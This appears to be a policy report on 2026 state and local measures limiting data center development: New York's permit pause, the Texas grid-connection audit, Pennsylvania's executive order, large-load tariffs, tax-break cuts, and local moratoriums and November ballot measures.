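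| Projects under way | Exempt if construction has begun; renewals and changes to existing permits also exempt | Exempt if DEC had found the application complete before July 14 |
| Required studies | DEC report within 18 months | Environmental statement; DEC report on water withdrawals within 12 months |
| Who pays for power | Large data centers pay the full cost of serving them | Regulators consider ways to make data centers pay |

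DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) describes the order as narrower than the bill, and overall it is. But the difference in threshold probably matters less than it seems. According to the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*, 28 large data centers are waiting to connect to the grid, with a total demand of 9,682 MW. That is an average of about 346 MW each, almost seven times the order's threshold. Some of the projects may be small, but most of the planned demand must come from sites that both measures cover.

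The order and the bill treat projects already under way differently, and neither is always more lenient. A developer who has a complete application but has not started building can get a permit under the order but could not under the bill. A developer who has started building but still needs another permit would be exempt under the bill, but the order can hold up that permit. The order also covers expansions of existing sites, while the bill would let DEC modify permits it had already issued.

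Neither would have helped a project like the one in Jay, Maine, which had not begun construction and still needed more permits when Mills vetoed LD 307. Hochul's pause therefore lacked the kind of exemption Mills had considered essential.

The bill contains instructions on who pays for power, while in her order Hochul mostly asks for ideas. She directed the Department of Public Service to consider a New York Grid Acceleration Fund, which could require data centers to pay for grid improvements in advance and contribute to an insurance pool against stranded assets. The department could also require data centers to use less power when the grid is strained, or to pay for new clean power and batteries.

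Hochul had begun some of this work before the order. In January she announced Energize NY Development, under which data centers would pay more for their energy or supply their own. She plans to pursue legislation in 2027 on tax incentives, including repealing data centers' sales tax exemption, and on how to divide infrastructure costs, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause Under Executive Order* (2026). Cole Jermyn, a lawyer at the Environmental Defense Fund, told Inside Climate News that executive orders "aren't usually the place" for detailed utility policy and that the order's effect would depend on what regulators did next.

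The order also told Empire State Development, the state's economic development agency, to publish a framework within 60 days to help localities negotiate community benefit agreements. It suggests payments for child care, schools, water treatment and lower energy bills, and a role for unions in setting wages and hiring. The bill would require developers to fund local improvements, while the order leaves towns to bargain for them.

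### How much development was at stake

The order cites nearly 12,000 MW of requests from data centers to connect to New York's grid as of May 2026. More than 8,000 MW of that joined the queue in 2025. The requests total about eighteen times the capacity of the data centers already operating in the New York and New Jersey market. That capacity was 657 MW at the end of 2025, according to figures from the real estate company Cushman & Wakefield cited by Inside Climate News.

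However, developers can ask to connect sites that they never build, and one of the order's justifications is the risk that utilities will invest for demand that doesn't "fully materialize". Inside Climate News counted only four hyperscale data centers operating in the state, with applications pending for 39 more.

The money at stake is also uncertain. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the state's pipeline at $10 billion but says much of it is at an early stage. That figure cannot cover all 12,000 MW in the grid queue. The Jay project's $550 million for 82 MW is about $6.7 million per megawatt. At that price, the full queue would cost about $80 billion, and $10 billion would pay for about 1,500 MW. Bisnow's figure probably covers the better-defined projects, while the queue includes many that are little more than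 a request.

"Halting" is too strong a word for either figure. Davis Wright Tremaine emphasizes that the order is not a blanket ban, and developers can still seek local approval and negotiate with utilities during the year. A project two years from construction might lose little time. The bigger problem for its developer is not knowing what the rules will be in 2027 or how much the site's electricity will cost.

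New York was also a small market before the pause. A report by the real estate company JLL, cited by Bisnow, found that the state had the second-highest commercial electricity rate in North America. New York's pause doesn't contradict Capstone's forecast, which concerned states outside the Northeast. A pause would be much more significant in Virginia, which had 11,275 MW of data centers operating at the end of 2025.

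### Reactions from unions, environmental groups and the industry

Mark McManus, president of a national union of plumbers and pipefitters, said the pause "kills good-paying union jobs". His members build data centers, so they could lose work during a year without new permits, even if the order eventually leads to better wages. The framework promises unions a say, but that would do little for members if construction stops.

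Technology companies and their supporters argued that stopping construction hurts local economies and helps China in the race to develop AI. Bisnow reported that people in the industry thought the size threshold was too low, since many planned sites exceed 100 MW. Bruce Blakeman, Hochul's Republican opponent, wanted local governments to make their own deals with technology companies. Hochul had held much the same position earlier in the year.

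Kate Boicourt, the Environmental Defense Fund's New York director, gave the best answer to Blakeman. She argued that if each municipality sets its own rules, a developer turned away by one can move to another. That is a reason for statewide standards, but New York faces the same problem because a developer can also move to another state.

New Jersey, a natural place for those projects to go, was also becoming less lenient. A week before the order, Governor Mikie Sherrill signed three bills on electricity costs, one of which created a separate rate-setting process for data centers.

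Environmental groups welcomed the order but wanted more. Eric Wood of the New York Public Interest Research Group called it "halfway between the billion-dollar tech industry and her constituents". Mitch Jones of Food & Water Watch hoped the state would extend the pause to nearly three years, the length his group originally proposed. He also wanted the pause to set a national precedent and predicted that other governors would feel pressure to issue their own orders.

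### The bill and the review in December 2026

The legislature's bill had still not become law by December 2, when Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* that it was on its way to the governor. In New York, legislators can hold a passed bill for months before delivering it, and the governor's time to act on it starts only when it arrives.

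A veto looks more likely than a signature. In *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S*, Hodgson Russ expected a veto by the end of the year, reasoning that the order had replaced the bill. Hochul had also soundly defeated Blakeman by November 9, when Lewis (2026) asked in *Here’s where key legislation stands with Gov. Kathy Hochul* how she would act on the year's remaining bills. Her reelection left her under less electoral pressure to sign than in July. Gonzalez, however, said the results strengthened the case for more safeguards (*Gonzalez renews data center bill push*, 2026). The environmental coalition NY Renews was also asking Hochul to sign before the end of the year (*Gov Hochul*, 2026).

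Signing the bill would still lengthen the pause, because the bill's one-year term starts when it becomes law. A signature in December 2026 would keep the pause going until December 2027, about five months beyond the one year Hochul promised. The bill would also apply the pause to sites between 20 and 50 MW and make the rate and renewable energy rules permanent.

The order remains in force, and the state is still deciding what to study. The Public Service Commission issued a draft scope for the environmental statement on September 17. The commission says the study would cover effects on electric customers, water supplies, air quality, noise and public health, according to *New York data center review will examine utility costs, water and neighborhood* (2026).

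Critics say the draft does not fit that description. In early November, 24 groups, including Earthjustice, told the commission that the scope dealt mainly with how data centers connect to the grid. According to readMedia's *Protect New Yorkers From AI Data Centers!* (2026), they also objected that the commission has limited expertise and argued that DEC, which specializes in water, air pollution and noise, should have a defined role. New York City's government submitted similar criticism. The groups have a good point about expertise, since Hochul justified the pause partly by citing effects on water and neighborhoods, and the state could not work out what rules to write about either from a study of grid connections.

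They also thought the commission was moving too fast. It first allowed 30 days for comments, then added two weeks, moving the deadline to the day after the November election. Krueger, Kelles and 54 other legislators asked for more time and for hearings across the state, in a letter described in the New York State Senate's *Legislators Urge PSC To Allow More Time For Public Comment* (2026). They cited the hearings that their own unsigned bill would require. But a longer process would take up more of the year, so legislators who want both a thorough study and no gap before permits resume probably need a longer pause too.

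The commission held its technical conference on October 28, two months before the deadline. Earthjustice asked for a second one on November 16 because the speakers had assumed that data centers would run on fossil fuels until at least 2035, according to readMedia's *Experts and Advocates Tell Hochul* (2026). A white paper on connecting large loads is due next, by February 12, 2027, and should contain the first full proposal on what data centers will have to do and pay. Until then, New York has a pause and a draft plan for a study, but no draft standards for data centers.

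Meanwhile, in September, Hochul announced new rules on transparency, safety and incident reporting for developers and operators, according to *Hochul Adds New Restrictions to Data Center Development in New York* (Hallum, 2026).

In November, TeraWulf, a developer that wants to build in Lansing, sued the town over records requests as a local data center ban advanced. A challenge to the governor's order itself would face some obstacles, because the pause is temporary and tied to a study, two of the features that Bommarito uses to tell a moratorium from an arbitrary freeze. The order would be easier to challenge if the study fell far behind or ignored the harms Hochul cited for stopping permits.

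### Did Maine influence New York?

New York's measures do not appear to be copied from Maine's. The shared 20 MW threshold isn't evidence of copying, because Krueger's bill already had it in February. Maine's definition of a data center depends on the equipment inside a building, while the New York bill's definition starts from whether a site receives utility service and has a peak demand of at least 1 MW, then lists uses such as web hosting and data processing. The order's definition is closer to Maine's, since both mention storing and processing data and cooling the equipment, but it would be hard to define a data center without mentioning these.

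The bill's exemption for projects under construction is more likely to be routine than a response to Mills's veto, since stopping half-built projects invites lawsuits.

New York also had a much closer model of its own, a law sponsored by Kelles that Hochul signed in November 2022. For two years, it stopped DEC from issuing air permits to certain fossil-fuel power plants that supplied cryptocurrency mines, and DEC had to prepare a generic environmental impact statement during the pause. Both the 2026 bill and the order likewise withhold environmental permits from an energy-intensive kind of computing while the state studies its effects. At a rally described in readMedia's *STOP THE RUSH TO BUILD AI DATA CENTERS!* (2026), advocates asked for the same kind of public hearings that New York had held on fracking during the review that ended in a statewide ban.

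The case that Maine's vote caused New York's is a little stronger because of the timing. Krueger and Kelles's bill had been pending for months when Maine voted, and both chambers of New York's legislature passed a pause seven weeks later. But New York's session runs from January to June, and legislators pass many of their bills in the final days. The bill had also changed in ways that would have won votes on their own. The pause was now shorter, at one year, and the package included union wages and protection for ratepayers. No New York legislator is known to have switched sides because of Maine.

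Officials' reasons were mostly about New York. Hochul spoke of utility bills, natural resources and uncertainty for New Yorkers. When Gonzalez announced the vote, she cited Virginia and Georgia, where people living near data centers had seen their utility bills rise. She used those states as warnings about data centers, which is different from following Maine's example.

Some news reports on New York's pause mention Maine. The Associated Press story and *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers* (Casper, 2026) both cite Maine's moratorium as background, describing it as a similar measure that a governor vetoed. These reports show that journalists connected the two states, but they provide little evidence about whether legislators did.

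The lack of references to Maine is weak evidence that its vote had no influence. By June, anyone trying to persuade Hochul had good reason not to mention a moratorium that another Democratic governor had just rejected. On July 10, four days before the order, advocates urged her in readMedia's *Governor Hochul* (2026) to follow New Jersey's governor, Mikie Sherrill, instead, with "Be Like Mikie!" in the headline. They may have been impressed by Maine's legislature and still have thought Sherrill was a better example for persuading a governor.

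Mills's veto of LD 307 may even have helped the effort in New York, because it meant New York could still be the first state to pause data centers. Gonzalez advertised her bill as the "First in the Nation If Signed", and Hochul's office promoted the order as the first statewide moratorium. But wanting to be first is a minor motive compared with electricity bills and an election, and there is no direct evidence that it changed anyone's decision.

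New York would probably have acted without Maine. It had a bill before Maine had written its moratorium, and it had a sponsor with a record on the subject, its own legal model, and 12,000 MW of requests that Maine did not have. Maine's vote may have made some legislators more confident that a pause could pass, but the more obvious cause of the order is that the legislature in Albany had passed a bill Hochul didn't want to sign.

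### New York as an example for other states

New York may prove a more useful example than Maine. Its pause is in force, so officials elsewhere can see whether developers leave, what the study finds and whether the state writes its rules in time. In *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold*, Randolph (2026) suggested it could be a test case for the country. Reuters had said the same of Maine before the veto. Darrell West, who studies technology policy at the Brookings Institution, called New York a "trendsetter state" and thought others might follow. In *New York Hits Pause on Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), the law firm Thompson Hine expected the influence to come from particular parts of the order, such as cost allocation and planning for large loads, which a state could adopt without a pause.

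By early December, New York still had the only known statewide pause on new data centers. Few legislatures meet between July and January, so the lack of new laws is weak evidence of how much New York has persuaded other states. The lack of new executive orders is somewhat stronger evidence, because a governor who wanted to copy Hochul could have acted without waiting for a legislative session.

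## Limits other than a moratorium in Texas, Pennsylvania and elsewhere

By early December 2026, New York was the only state to have paused permits for new data centers, but many others had made data centers slower to connect to the grid, more expensive to supply or more heavily taxed. In *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (August 2026), the law firm McGuireWoods listed Texas and Pennsylvania alongside New York. It wrote that Texas had "halted new data center grid connections" and that Pennsylvania had "enacted" what its governor called the strictest guardrails in the nation. In fact, Texas held up only large connections, and Pennsylvania's rules came from an executive order rather than a law because the state Senate would not pass them.

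### The Texas halt on grid connections

The Texas halt began with an August 3 letter from Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, to the Public Utility Commission of Texas, which regulates utilities, and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state. Abbott (2026) told them to carry out "a comprehensive verification and audit" of all data centers seeking to connect to ERCOT's grid before letting any more move forward. He also told them to refuse to connect any project that did not comply.

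Abbott's main reason was the size of the queue. Developers had asked ERCOT to connect about 474,000 MW, more than five times the grid's record demand, and data centers accounted for roughly 90% of it. Based on their electricity use, all U.S. data centers drew an average of about 22,000 MW in 2024, so the data center requests in Texas came to nearly twenty times that. Developers will probably build far less than they requested. Utility Dive's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* (2026) reports that, according to experts, many of the requests may be speculative or duplicates.

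ERCOT acted the same afternoon. It was about to sort some 300 projects of 75 MW or more, most of them data centers, for Batch Zero, a one-time study of their effect on the grid. ERCOT told utilities in its *Update Regarding Batch Zero Timelines and Processes* (2026) that it would miss the August 7 deadline for sorting them because of the governor's letter. It also stopped giving data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more the final approval they need to start drawing power. ERCOT (2026) reported that 17 projects were waiting only for that approval. Together they would eventually draw 6,608 MW, about 80 times as much as the data center planned in Jay, Maine.

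During the halt, ERCOT could still connect other large users, such as factories, and data centers below 75 MW continued through their utilities' usual process. Developers could keep building and applying for local permits. Data centers that generate all their own power or are outside ERCOT's territory don't need ERCOT's approval, so the halt didn't affect them. The commission also let ERCOT continue processing projects during the audit, and on September 3 ERCOT sent utilities the provisional results of its sorting.

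Abbott set no end date for the halt on final approvals, but it was due to last at least four months because ERCOT planned to file its reports on December 10, a week before a commission meeting. Projects further back in the queue will be delayed longer. ERCOT was due to finish the Batch Zero study by April 9, 2027, but Chad Seely, one of its senior vice presidents, said in August that it would miss that date. An analyst at the investment bank Jefferies thought the 2027 legislative session could add to the delay.

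Seely told the commission that ERCOT had already planned similar checks for the following months and moved them forward at the governor's request, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. Developers must show that they control their site and have ordered equipment with long delivery times. They must also have put up $50,000 per megawatt, or $5 million for a 100 MW data center. ERCOT disqualifies projects that fail the checks or don't respond. Many developers seem to have been unprepared, since ERCOT found only about 18% of the first 290 technical models they submitted acceptable on first review.

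Abbott's main addition was a set of questions about each project's tax breaks, power sources, water use, owners and plans to limit noise and traffic. State agencies had already asked operators about water and power, but only 28 companies had answered. ERCOT put the new questions to developers of data centers of 25 MW or more, including 157 data centers and cryptocurrency mines too small for Batch Zero.

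Residents may not see most of the answers. KWBU's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reported that in early December ERCOT was asking developers for permission to publish them. Only six of more than 400 projects had agreed, according to *ERCOT wants data centers to publicly disclose project details* (Foxhall, 2026). The audit could still help legislators write rules, but it will do little to help a town find out how much water a nearby data center would use.

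Observers disagreed about whether to call these measures a moratorium. Utility Dive did, and Inside Climate News wrote of an "effective pause". The law firm Gibson Dunn told clients in *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) that the directive "is not a moratorium on data center development". Pillsbury (2026), another law firm, wrote that regulators "have not halted data center development".

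The law firms are right that Texas has no moratorium on data center development, but the state did impose a temporary one, tied to a study, on an approval that a large data center on the grid needs before it can open. The developer in Jay feared a similar situation, with permission to build but not to operate. The Texas halt is narrower than LD 307, but it delayed far more planned demand than Maine's bill could have.

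Large, well-funded developers may not mind the audit much. Pillsbury suggested that they could benefit if it removes speculative projects ahead of them in the queue. This may be why industry leaders praised the audit while policy watchers doubted that it would slow growth. *Data center audit lacks specifics* (Cobler, 2026) described both reactions less than two weeks after the letter.

Abbott was also running for reelection, and a June poll had found that 56% of Texans opposed building data centers in their communities. ERCOT's timetable meant that no large data center would get final approval until after the November vote. Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called the audit a late response and said he could have called a special session. The legislature had no regular session in 2026, so an executive directive was the quickest way for Texas to act. In 2025, legislators had already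 passed Senate Bill 6, which required users of 75 MW or more to disclose information and cut their demand when the grid is short of power, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026).

### Pennsylvania's executive order

Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro, a Democrat, signed *Executive Order 2026-05* (2026) on August 18. It applies to new permit applications for data centers with a peak demand of more than 25 MW. In May, Shapiro had published the Governor's Responsible Infrastructure Development (GRID) requirements as voluntary standards for developers. The order made them permit conditions, according to DLA Piper's *Pennsylvania executive order establishes state compliance framework* (2026).

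A developer who accepts the requirements signs a binding agreement with the state's Department of Environmental Protection. It must then:

- pay the full cost of the power plants, lines and other equipment its project needs
- consult residents and local governments early enough for them to influence the design
- hire and train local workers, and sign a community benefit agreement
- meet strict environmental standards, including on saving water

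Developers who refuse can still apply, but the process is slower.

| | Developer signs the agreement | Developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| State starts its review | As each application arrives | After the project has all local approvals and any water permissions it needs |
| State issues permits | One by one, once the project has all local approvals | Only after reviewing every application the project needs |
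| State's guaranteed deadlines | Apply once the project has local approvals | Do not apply |

Under Pennsylvania's executive order, a developer who refuses to make the commitment faces a slower review and loses a tax break but can still get permits. The press release from the governor's office, *Governor Shapiro Signs Executive Order* (2026), is misleading on this point. It opens by describing an order to review applications "only" from developers who have made the commitment, although it describes the slower route further down.

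The rule on local approval applies to everyone. Developers already needed a town's approval under its zoning rules, but the state could issue environmental permits before they had it. Now the state waits for that approval before issuing permits. *Pennsylvania Gov. Shapiro signs order to limit new data centers* (Aton and Marshall, 2026) concluded that the order would effectively halt projects that local officials oppose. A town's power under the order depends on its own ordinance, because the order refers to approvals that local rules already require and does not create a new veto.

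Shapiro also removed data centers from the state's fast-track permit program and barred state agencies from signing nondisclosure agreements about them. The ban does not mention agreements that towns sign. Existing state law requires data center operators to report their energy and water use by July 1 each year, starting in 2027.

The order has less force on electricity. It directs the governor's special counsel for energy affordability to press the state's utility commission for new rules, which the commission can adopt or reject. One rule would require utilities to cut off data centers before other customers in an emergency, unless a data center had secured enough new power to cover its whole demand.

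Shapiro called his order the "strictest in the nation", which is hard to defend given New York's pause. *Gov Shapiro signs data center executive order* (2026), from the news site LevittownNow, pointed out that the order fell short of a moratorium and did not reverse state tax incentives. The description is more plausible if it refers to how much a developer has to promise to build. Even then, the state can add the requirements to permits only "to the extent permitted by law", and any later governor can rescind the order.

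Shapiro would have preferred a law. In *Gov Shapiro's remarks at signing ceremony*, he said the House had passed the requirements with votes from both parties, the Senate had refused to bring them up, and he had "no other option" but to act alone. The Next Web's *Pennsylvania just made itself one of the hardest US states* counted four data center bills that had passed the House and stalled in the Senate.

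The order affects fewer projects than the headlines imply. Public databases listed more than 100 proposed data centers in Pennsylvania, but only 58 had discussed permits with the department. Fifteen had applied for at least one permit, according to the press release, though the order refers to applications for 20 facilities. Five had all the permits they needed for their first phase.

Unions reacted much better to Shapiro's conditions than to New York's pause. Rob Bair, president of Pennsylvania's building trades council, called Shapiro's approach "reasonable, measured" and said his members did not have to choose between construction jobs and protecting consumers. Unlike a pause, the conditions let developers hire union members immediately. Democrats in states where unions defeated tighter rules, such as Minnesota and Illinois, have reason to note the difference in union reaction.

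### Large-load tariffs

The most common data center laws in 2026 dealt with who pays for electricity, the question large-load tariffs are meant to settle. Virginia passed one, SB 253/HB 1393, in the same session in which a House committee postponed the state's moratorium bill until 2027. The Virginia law directs regulators to ensure that households do not subsidize users of 25 MW or more, according to ION Analytics. Oklahoma's law starts at 75 MW and Alabama's at 150 MW.

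These tariffs often include a minimum payment, which matters because a utility has to build for the demand a customer requests, whether or not the customer ever uses it. Suppose a utility spends $60 million on lines and a substation for a data center that has requested 100 MW. To recover the money over ten years, it needs $6 million a year, leaving out interest. It charges the data center $60,000 a year for each megawatt it uses, which covers the cost if the site uses all 100 MW. But the company's plans change and it uses only 40 MW. Regulators let the utility recover the shortfall from its 200,000 other customers.

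| Situation | Data center pays per year | Other customers pay per year | Cost to each of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses 100 MW | $6 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| Uses 40 MW, no minimum payment | $2.4 million | $3.6 million | $18 |
| Uses 40 MW, must pay for at least 80 MW | $4.8 million | $1.2 million | $6 |

The minimum payment cuts the cost to other customers by two-thirds. It matters even more if the data center closes after four years, with $36 million still to recover. The company would owe $28.8 million of that under a ten-year contract with the same minimum. Without such a contract, other customers would pay the full $36 million unless another large user took over the equipment.

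A contract is only useful if the company can pay. At the Texas rate of $50,000 per megawatt, a deposit for 100 megawatts would be $5 million, enough for about one year of minimum payments. Regulators therefore have good reason to ask for more security from a developer without a large parent company or a committed tenant.

A minimum payment for grid equipment also does not address the price of power, which data centers can raise for everyone by competing for a limited supply. PJM, which runs the regional grid that includes Pennsylvania, holds auctions to pay power plants for being available when demand peaks. Shapiro's order cites PJM's independent market monitor, which attributed $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the cost of the last four auctions to data centers. New York's unsigned bill is meant to recover such market costs, but most of the 2026 laws focus on the cost of serving the data center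 itself.

Pennsylvania's utility commission approved a model large-load tariff on April 30, but utilities can choose whether to use it, according to PA Environment Daily's *PA Public Utility Commission Moves To Protect Consumers* (2026).

### Cuts to tax exemptions

Several states have limited tax breaks for data centers. In Arizona, Governor Katie Hobbs, a Democrat, signed a budget on June 13 that halts the state's data center tax credits for three years. Reports also call this a moratorium, although developers can build as much as before. Washington State removed certain exemptions in April, and Oregon barred new data centers from its standard property tax break in enterprise zones. Maine's LD 713 also limits tax breaks for data centers.

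Some states attached conditions to data center tax breaks or paused them without a new law. Indiana now requires a developer to reach an agreement with local officials before claiming state incentives. In Ohio, Governor Mike DeWine, a Republican, told the state's tax credit authority in May to stop considering new requests while legislators study the subject.

The revenue at stake makes these cuts appealing to legislators who have no objection to data centers. Pennsylvania's exemption covers sales tax on equipment, and Shapiro's administration warned that it could cost $517 million a year by 2030–31. At the state's 6% rate, that would mean about $8.6 billion of untaxed purchases a year. Shapiro kept the exemption but made new applicants follow the GRID requirements to get it.

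Ending a tax exemption is a weak way to limit building if companies care most about speed, as Arjun Krishnaswami of the Federation of American Scientists argued in April. Losing Pennsylvania's exemption would cost a developer $60 million on $1 billion of equipment. Some developers would move their project to another state to avoid that cost, but others would pay it to open a year earlier.

### How many laws states passed

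By June 14, legislators in 46 states had filed around 200 bills on data centers in 2026, and 16 states had enacted 30 laws, according to an analysis by the news service Debtwire published by ION Analytics. Ten of the laws mainly protected residential ratepayers, ten concerned grid capacity and planning, five dealt with water and the environment, and five dealt with tax breaks. Virginia passed nine of the 30. MultiState counted many more bills, as totals depend heavily on what a tracker includes.

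The rate-setting law that New Jersey Governor Mikie Sherrill signed in July brings the total to at least 31 laws in 17 states. The actual number is probably higher, because several legislatures were still meeting in mid-June. ION Analytics also counted executive actions by seven governors, and those of Hochul and Abbott bring that number to at least nine.

Many of these laws came before Maine's vote, so the counts are not evidence that Maine set off a surge. McGuireWoods counted more than 40 data center laws in 2025, before any state legislature had passed a pause. Of the 21 laws that Debtwire found outside Virginia, at least ten took effect or received a governor's approval before April 14, the day of the Maine Senate's final vote. Nebraska's governor signed two more that day, and the Maine vote came in the evening.

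The party pattern also differs from that of moratoriums. Republicans held the governorship and controlled the legislature in ten of Debtwire's 16 states, counting Nebraska, whose legislature is officially nonpartisan. Anthony Elmo predicted that restrictions would come mainly from Democratic states, which fits the pauses that legislators passed in Maine and New York but not the laws on electricity costs. A Republican who wants to protect ratepayers can support a large-load tariff without opposing construction.

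### Alternatives to a pause, and mentions of Maine

Several states passed milder laws instead of a moratorium, whether or not the sponsors described them as alternatives. Moratorium bills died or stalled in Maryland, Oklahoma, South Dakota and Virginia in 2026, and all four states enacted laws about who pays for data centers' electricity. In Minnesota, the union leader Tom Dicklich had publicly argued for giving existing rules a chance first.

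Abbott and Shapiro did not present their measures as a substitute for a moratorium in their official documents. Abbott's letter concerns grid reliability and does not use the word "moratorium". Shapiro offered his order as a replacement for the bills that the Senate had blocked, although a three-year pause with the same 25 MW threshold had been pending in the Pennsylvania House in July. Reporters compared his order with New York's moratorium.

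Abbott's letter and Shapiro's order and press release don't mention Maine. Both governors were running for reelection and had little to gain from citing another state's vetoed bill, so the omission is weak evidence about what influenced them. But both gave local reasons for acting, and the size of the queue in Texas would have justified an audit even if Maine had never voted.

In May, McGuireWoods presented Maine's bill as a template for other states. In August it still warned developers that states would copy one another, but it named Oklahoma's, Tennessee's and Florida's laws on electricity costs as the templates.

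## Local bans and ballot votes in Maine and nationwide

Most legislatures that considered a data center pause in 2026 rejected it or let it die, but hundreds of towns, cities and counties were considering limits of their own. In Maine, local officials began acting within weeks of the failed override, and some cited the loss of the state moratorium as their reason. In other states, many local fights had started before Maine's legislature voted.

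### Maine towns after the veto

After Governor Mills vetoed LD 307, its sponsor, Melanie Sachs, urged municipalities to consider their own moratoriums. In May the Sanford City Council voted for a 91-day pause, until August 21, which stalled a proposal for a 1,000-acre project along the Mousam River. Maine Morning Star's *Local Maine officials look to pause data center development* reported that the city also planned a task force to recommend permanent rules. State law allows a first moratorium of up to 180 days, about twice the time Sanford gave its task force.

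The day before Sanford's vote, officials in Brunswick and Westbrook advanced proposals that covered smaller data centers than LD 307 did. Brunswick's proposal used the state bill's definition of a data center, but councilors lowered the threshold from 20 MW to 1 MW. Westbrook's had no threshold and would have stopped the siting, permitting, construction and operation of any data center. Some Westbrook councilors supported advancing it but were uneasy about halting an entire industry.

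Brunswick's proposal is the clearest known case of another government copying text from LD 307, but it is a limited one because a Maine town has good reason to use the same definition as a bill its own legislature might pass again. Brunswick also had little to lose by setting a lower threshold that covered smaller sites, since it had no large project to protect, while state legislators had to consider projects in Jay, Sanford and Limestone. The moratorium would not have affected Brunswick's one existing data center, which doesn't power AI.

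Local pauses then spread quickly. *Maine towns are passing moratoriums on data centers. Why hasn’t South Portland?* (Richie, 2026) reports that many of South Portland's neighbors had adopted one by the end of June. Eastport adopted a moratorium after a proposal for an underwater data center. *Bucksport approves temporary data center ban* (Walztoni, 2026) reports that in October Bucksport approved a pause that the town could lift in less than six months if it updated its rules.

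Some towns acted even though no data center was planned there. *Why this conservative Maine town is trying to ban data centers* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Dover-Foxcroft was considering a six-month ban in September, although a data center was unlikely to come there. Such a town has a weaker legal case than Sanford, because Maine law requires it to show that a moratorium is necessary. But with no developer waiting to build, there may be nobody with a reason to sue.

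On October 28, The Maine Monitor, a nonprofit news outlet, reported that at least 21 Maine municipalities had already adopted moratoriums or similar ordinances. On November 3, voters in at least eight more towns approved bans, seven of them for 180 days. The eighth, North Berwick, banned data center development permanently, with 78% in favor. That brings the total to at least 29, or about 6% of Maine's nearly 500 municipalities, though some of the early pauses included in that count may have expired.

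North Berwick chose in June to skip a moratorium. Officials there said that sending an ordinance to the November ballot could produce a ban sooner (Oss, 2026, *Why North Berwick plans to skip a data center moratorium*). Their reasoning makes sense for a town that already knows what rules it wants.

Most of the other towns paused development to give both themselves and the state time to act. A 180-day pause that began on election day would end on May 2, 2027, during the next legislative session. All three candidates to succeed Mills had said they would have signed the bill she vetoed to protect the Jay project, which has since stalled. If Grohoski's new bill passes as an emergency measure, it could replace the local pauses in the spring. Otherwise, towns that want to keep their pauses would have to renew them, and a town that has spent six months waiting for the state to act could have trouble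 showing the progress that state law requires.

### How many local moratoriums there are

By early August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause data center construction, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026), an article from the energy news service E&E News. Most of these measures were pauses rather than outright bans. Aton wrote that governors and state lawmakers had hesitated to follow New York's statewide pause and were "starting to get left behind" by local officials.

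New York's statewide pause was the first, but it may no longer be the only one. According to an opinion article published before the November election by Common Dreams, a progressive news site, Oregon Governor Tina Kotek halted state permits for data centers and called for a longer moratorium. The article is imprecise about details, however. It also says Governor Abbott paused "new permits" in Texas, when the Texas measure held up grid connections.

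There is no reliable national total for local moratoriums, but the minimum is 54 if Maine is one of the "most states" where local governments have acted. That counts 29 municipalities in Maine and one local government in each of 25 other states, since "most states" means at least 26. The real number is almost certainly well above that, because Maine is unlikely to be the only state where dozens of places acted.

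*Before Breaking Ground*, a guide from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), covers a smaller sample of 42 local ordinances and ballot measures, 33 of which passed in 2026. FAS says the list is not exhaustive, and it includes rules on matters such as noise as well as moratoriums. Still, it suggests that local regulation became much more common in 2026.

The earliest local actions predate LD 307's moratorium text. In November 2024, voters in Warrenton, Virginia, removed the council members who had supported an Amazon data center. DeKalb County, Georgia, adopted its 100-day pause in 2025. In Festus, Missouri, four council members lost their seats over a $6 billion data center, according to Michigan Public's *Data center disputes have been local. But the midterms might change that* (2026), published six days after Maine's final vote.

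### The November 3 ballot measures

CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centers in 10 states on November 3, as quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The election site Ballotpedia also counted 41. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) gives Ballotpedia's breakdown, in which voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centers and defeated 13 that favored them. The remaining measure, in Harwood, North Dakota, was the industry's only win.

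| What the measure would do | Number | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban all data centers | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida | Approved |
| Ban large data centers, or all with narrow exceptions | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine | Approved |
| Pause development for six months | 3 | Maine | Approved |
| Require voters to approve certain projects | 2 | Ohio, Wisconsin | Approved |
| Apply zoning rules to unzoned areas | 2 | Ohio | Approved |
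| Require financial guarantees from developers | 1 | Ohio | Approved |
| Express opposition, without legal force | 2 | Illinois | Approved |
| Express support, without legal force | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio | Defeated |
| Rezone land or allow data centers on it | 5 | Ohio (4), Nevada | Defeated |
| Uphold terms for talks with a developer | 1 | Ohio | Defeated |
| Add a review for industrial projects | 1 | North Dakota | Defeated |

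Only 20 of the 41 measures imposed a ban or a pause, and nine had no legal force. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, therefore overstates the results in writing that voters outside Harwood either banned construction or halted all planned facilities. Harwood's result is a modest victory for the industry, since voters there rejected a proposed review requirement for certain industrial developments, which is different from voting to have a data center.

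Common Dreams reported that communities in 10 states passed 43 out of 44 initiatives to ban or pause construction. "Passed" is the wrong word for the 13 questions that voters defeated. The total is probably larger than Ballotpedia's 41 because of Maine, where Ballotpedia includes only four measures, half as many as The Maine Monitor found. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) explains that Maine's Secretary of State doesn't report local questions, so trackers have to collect each result from the town.

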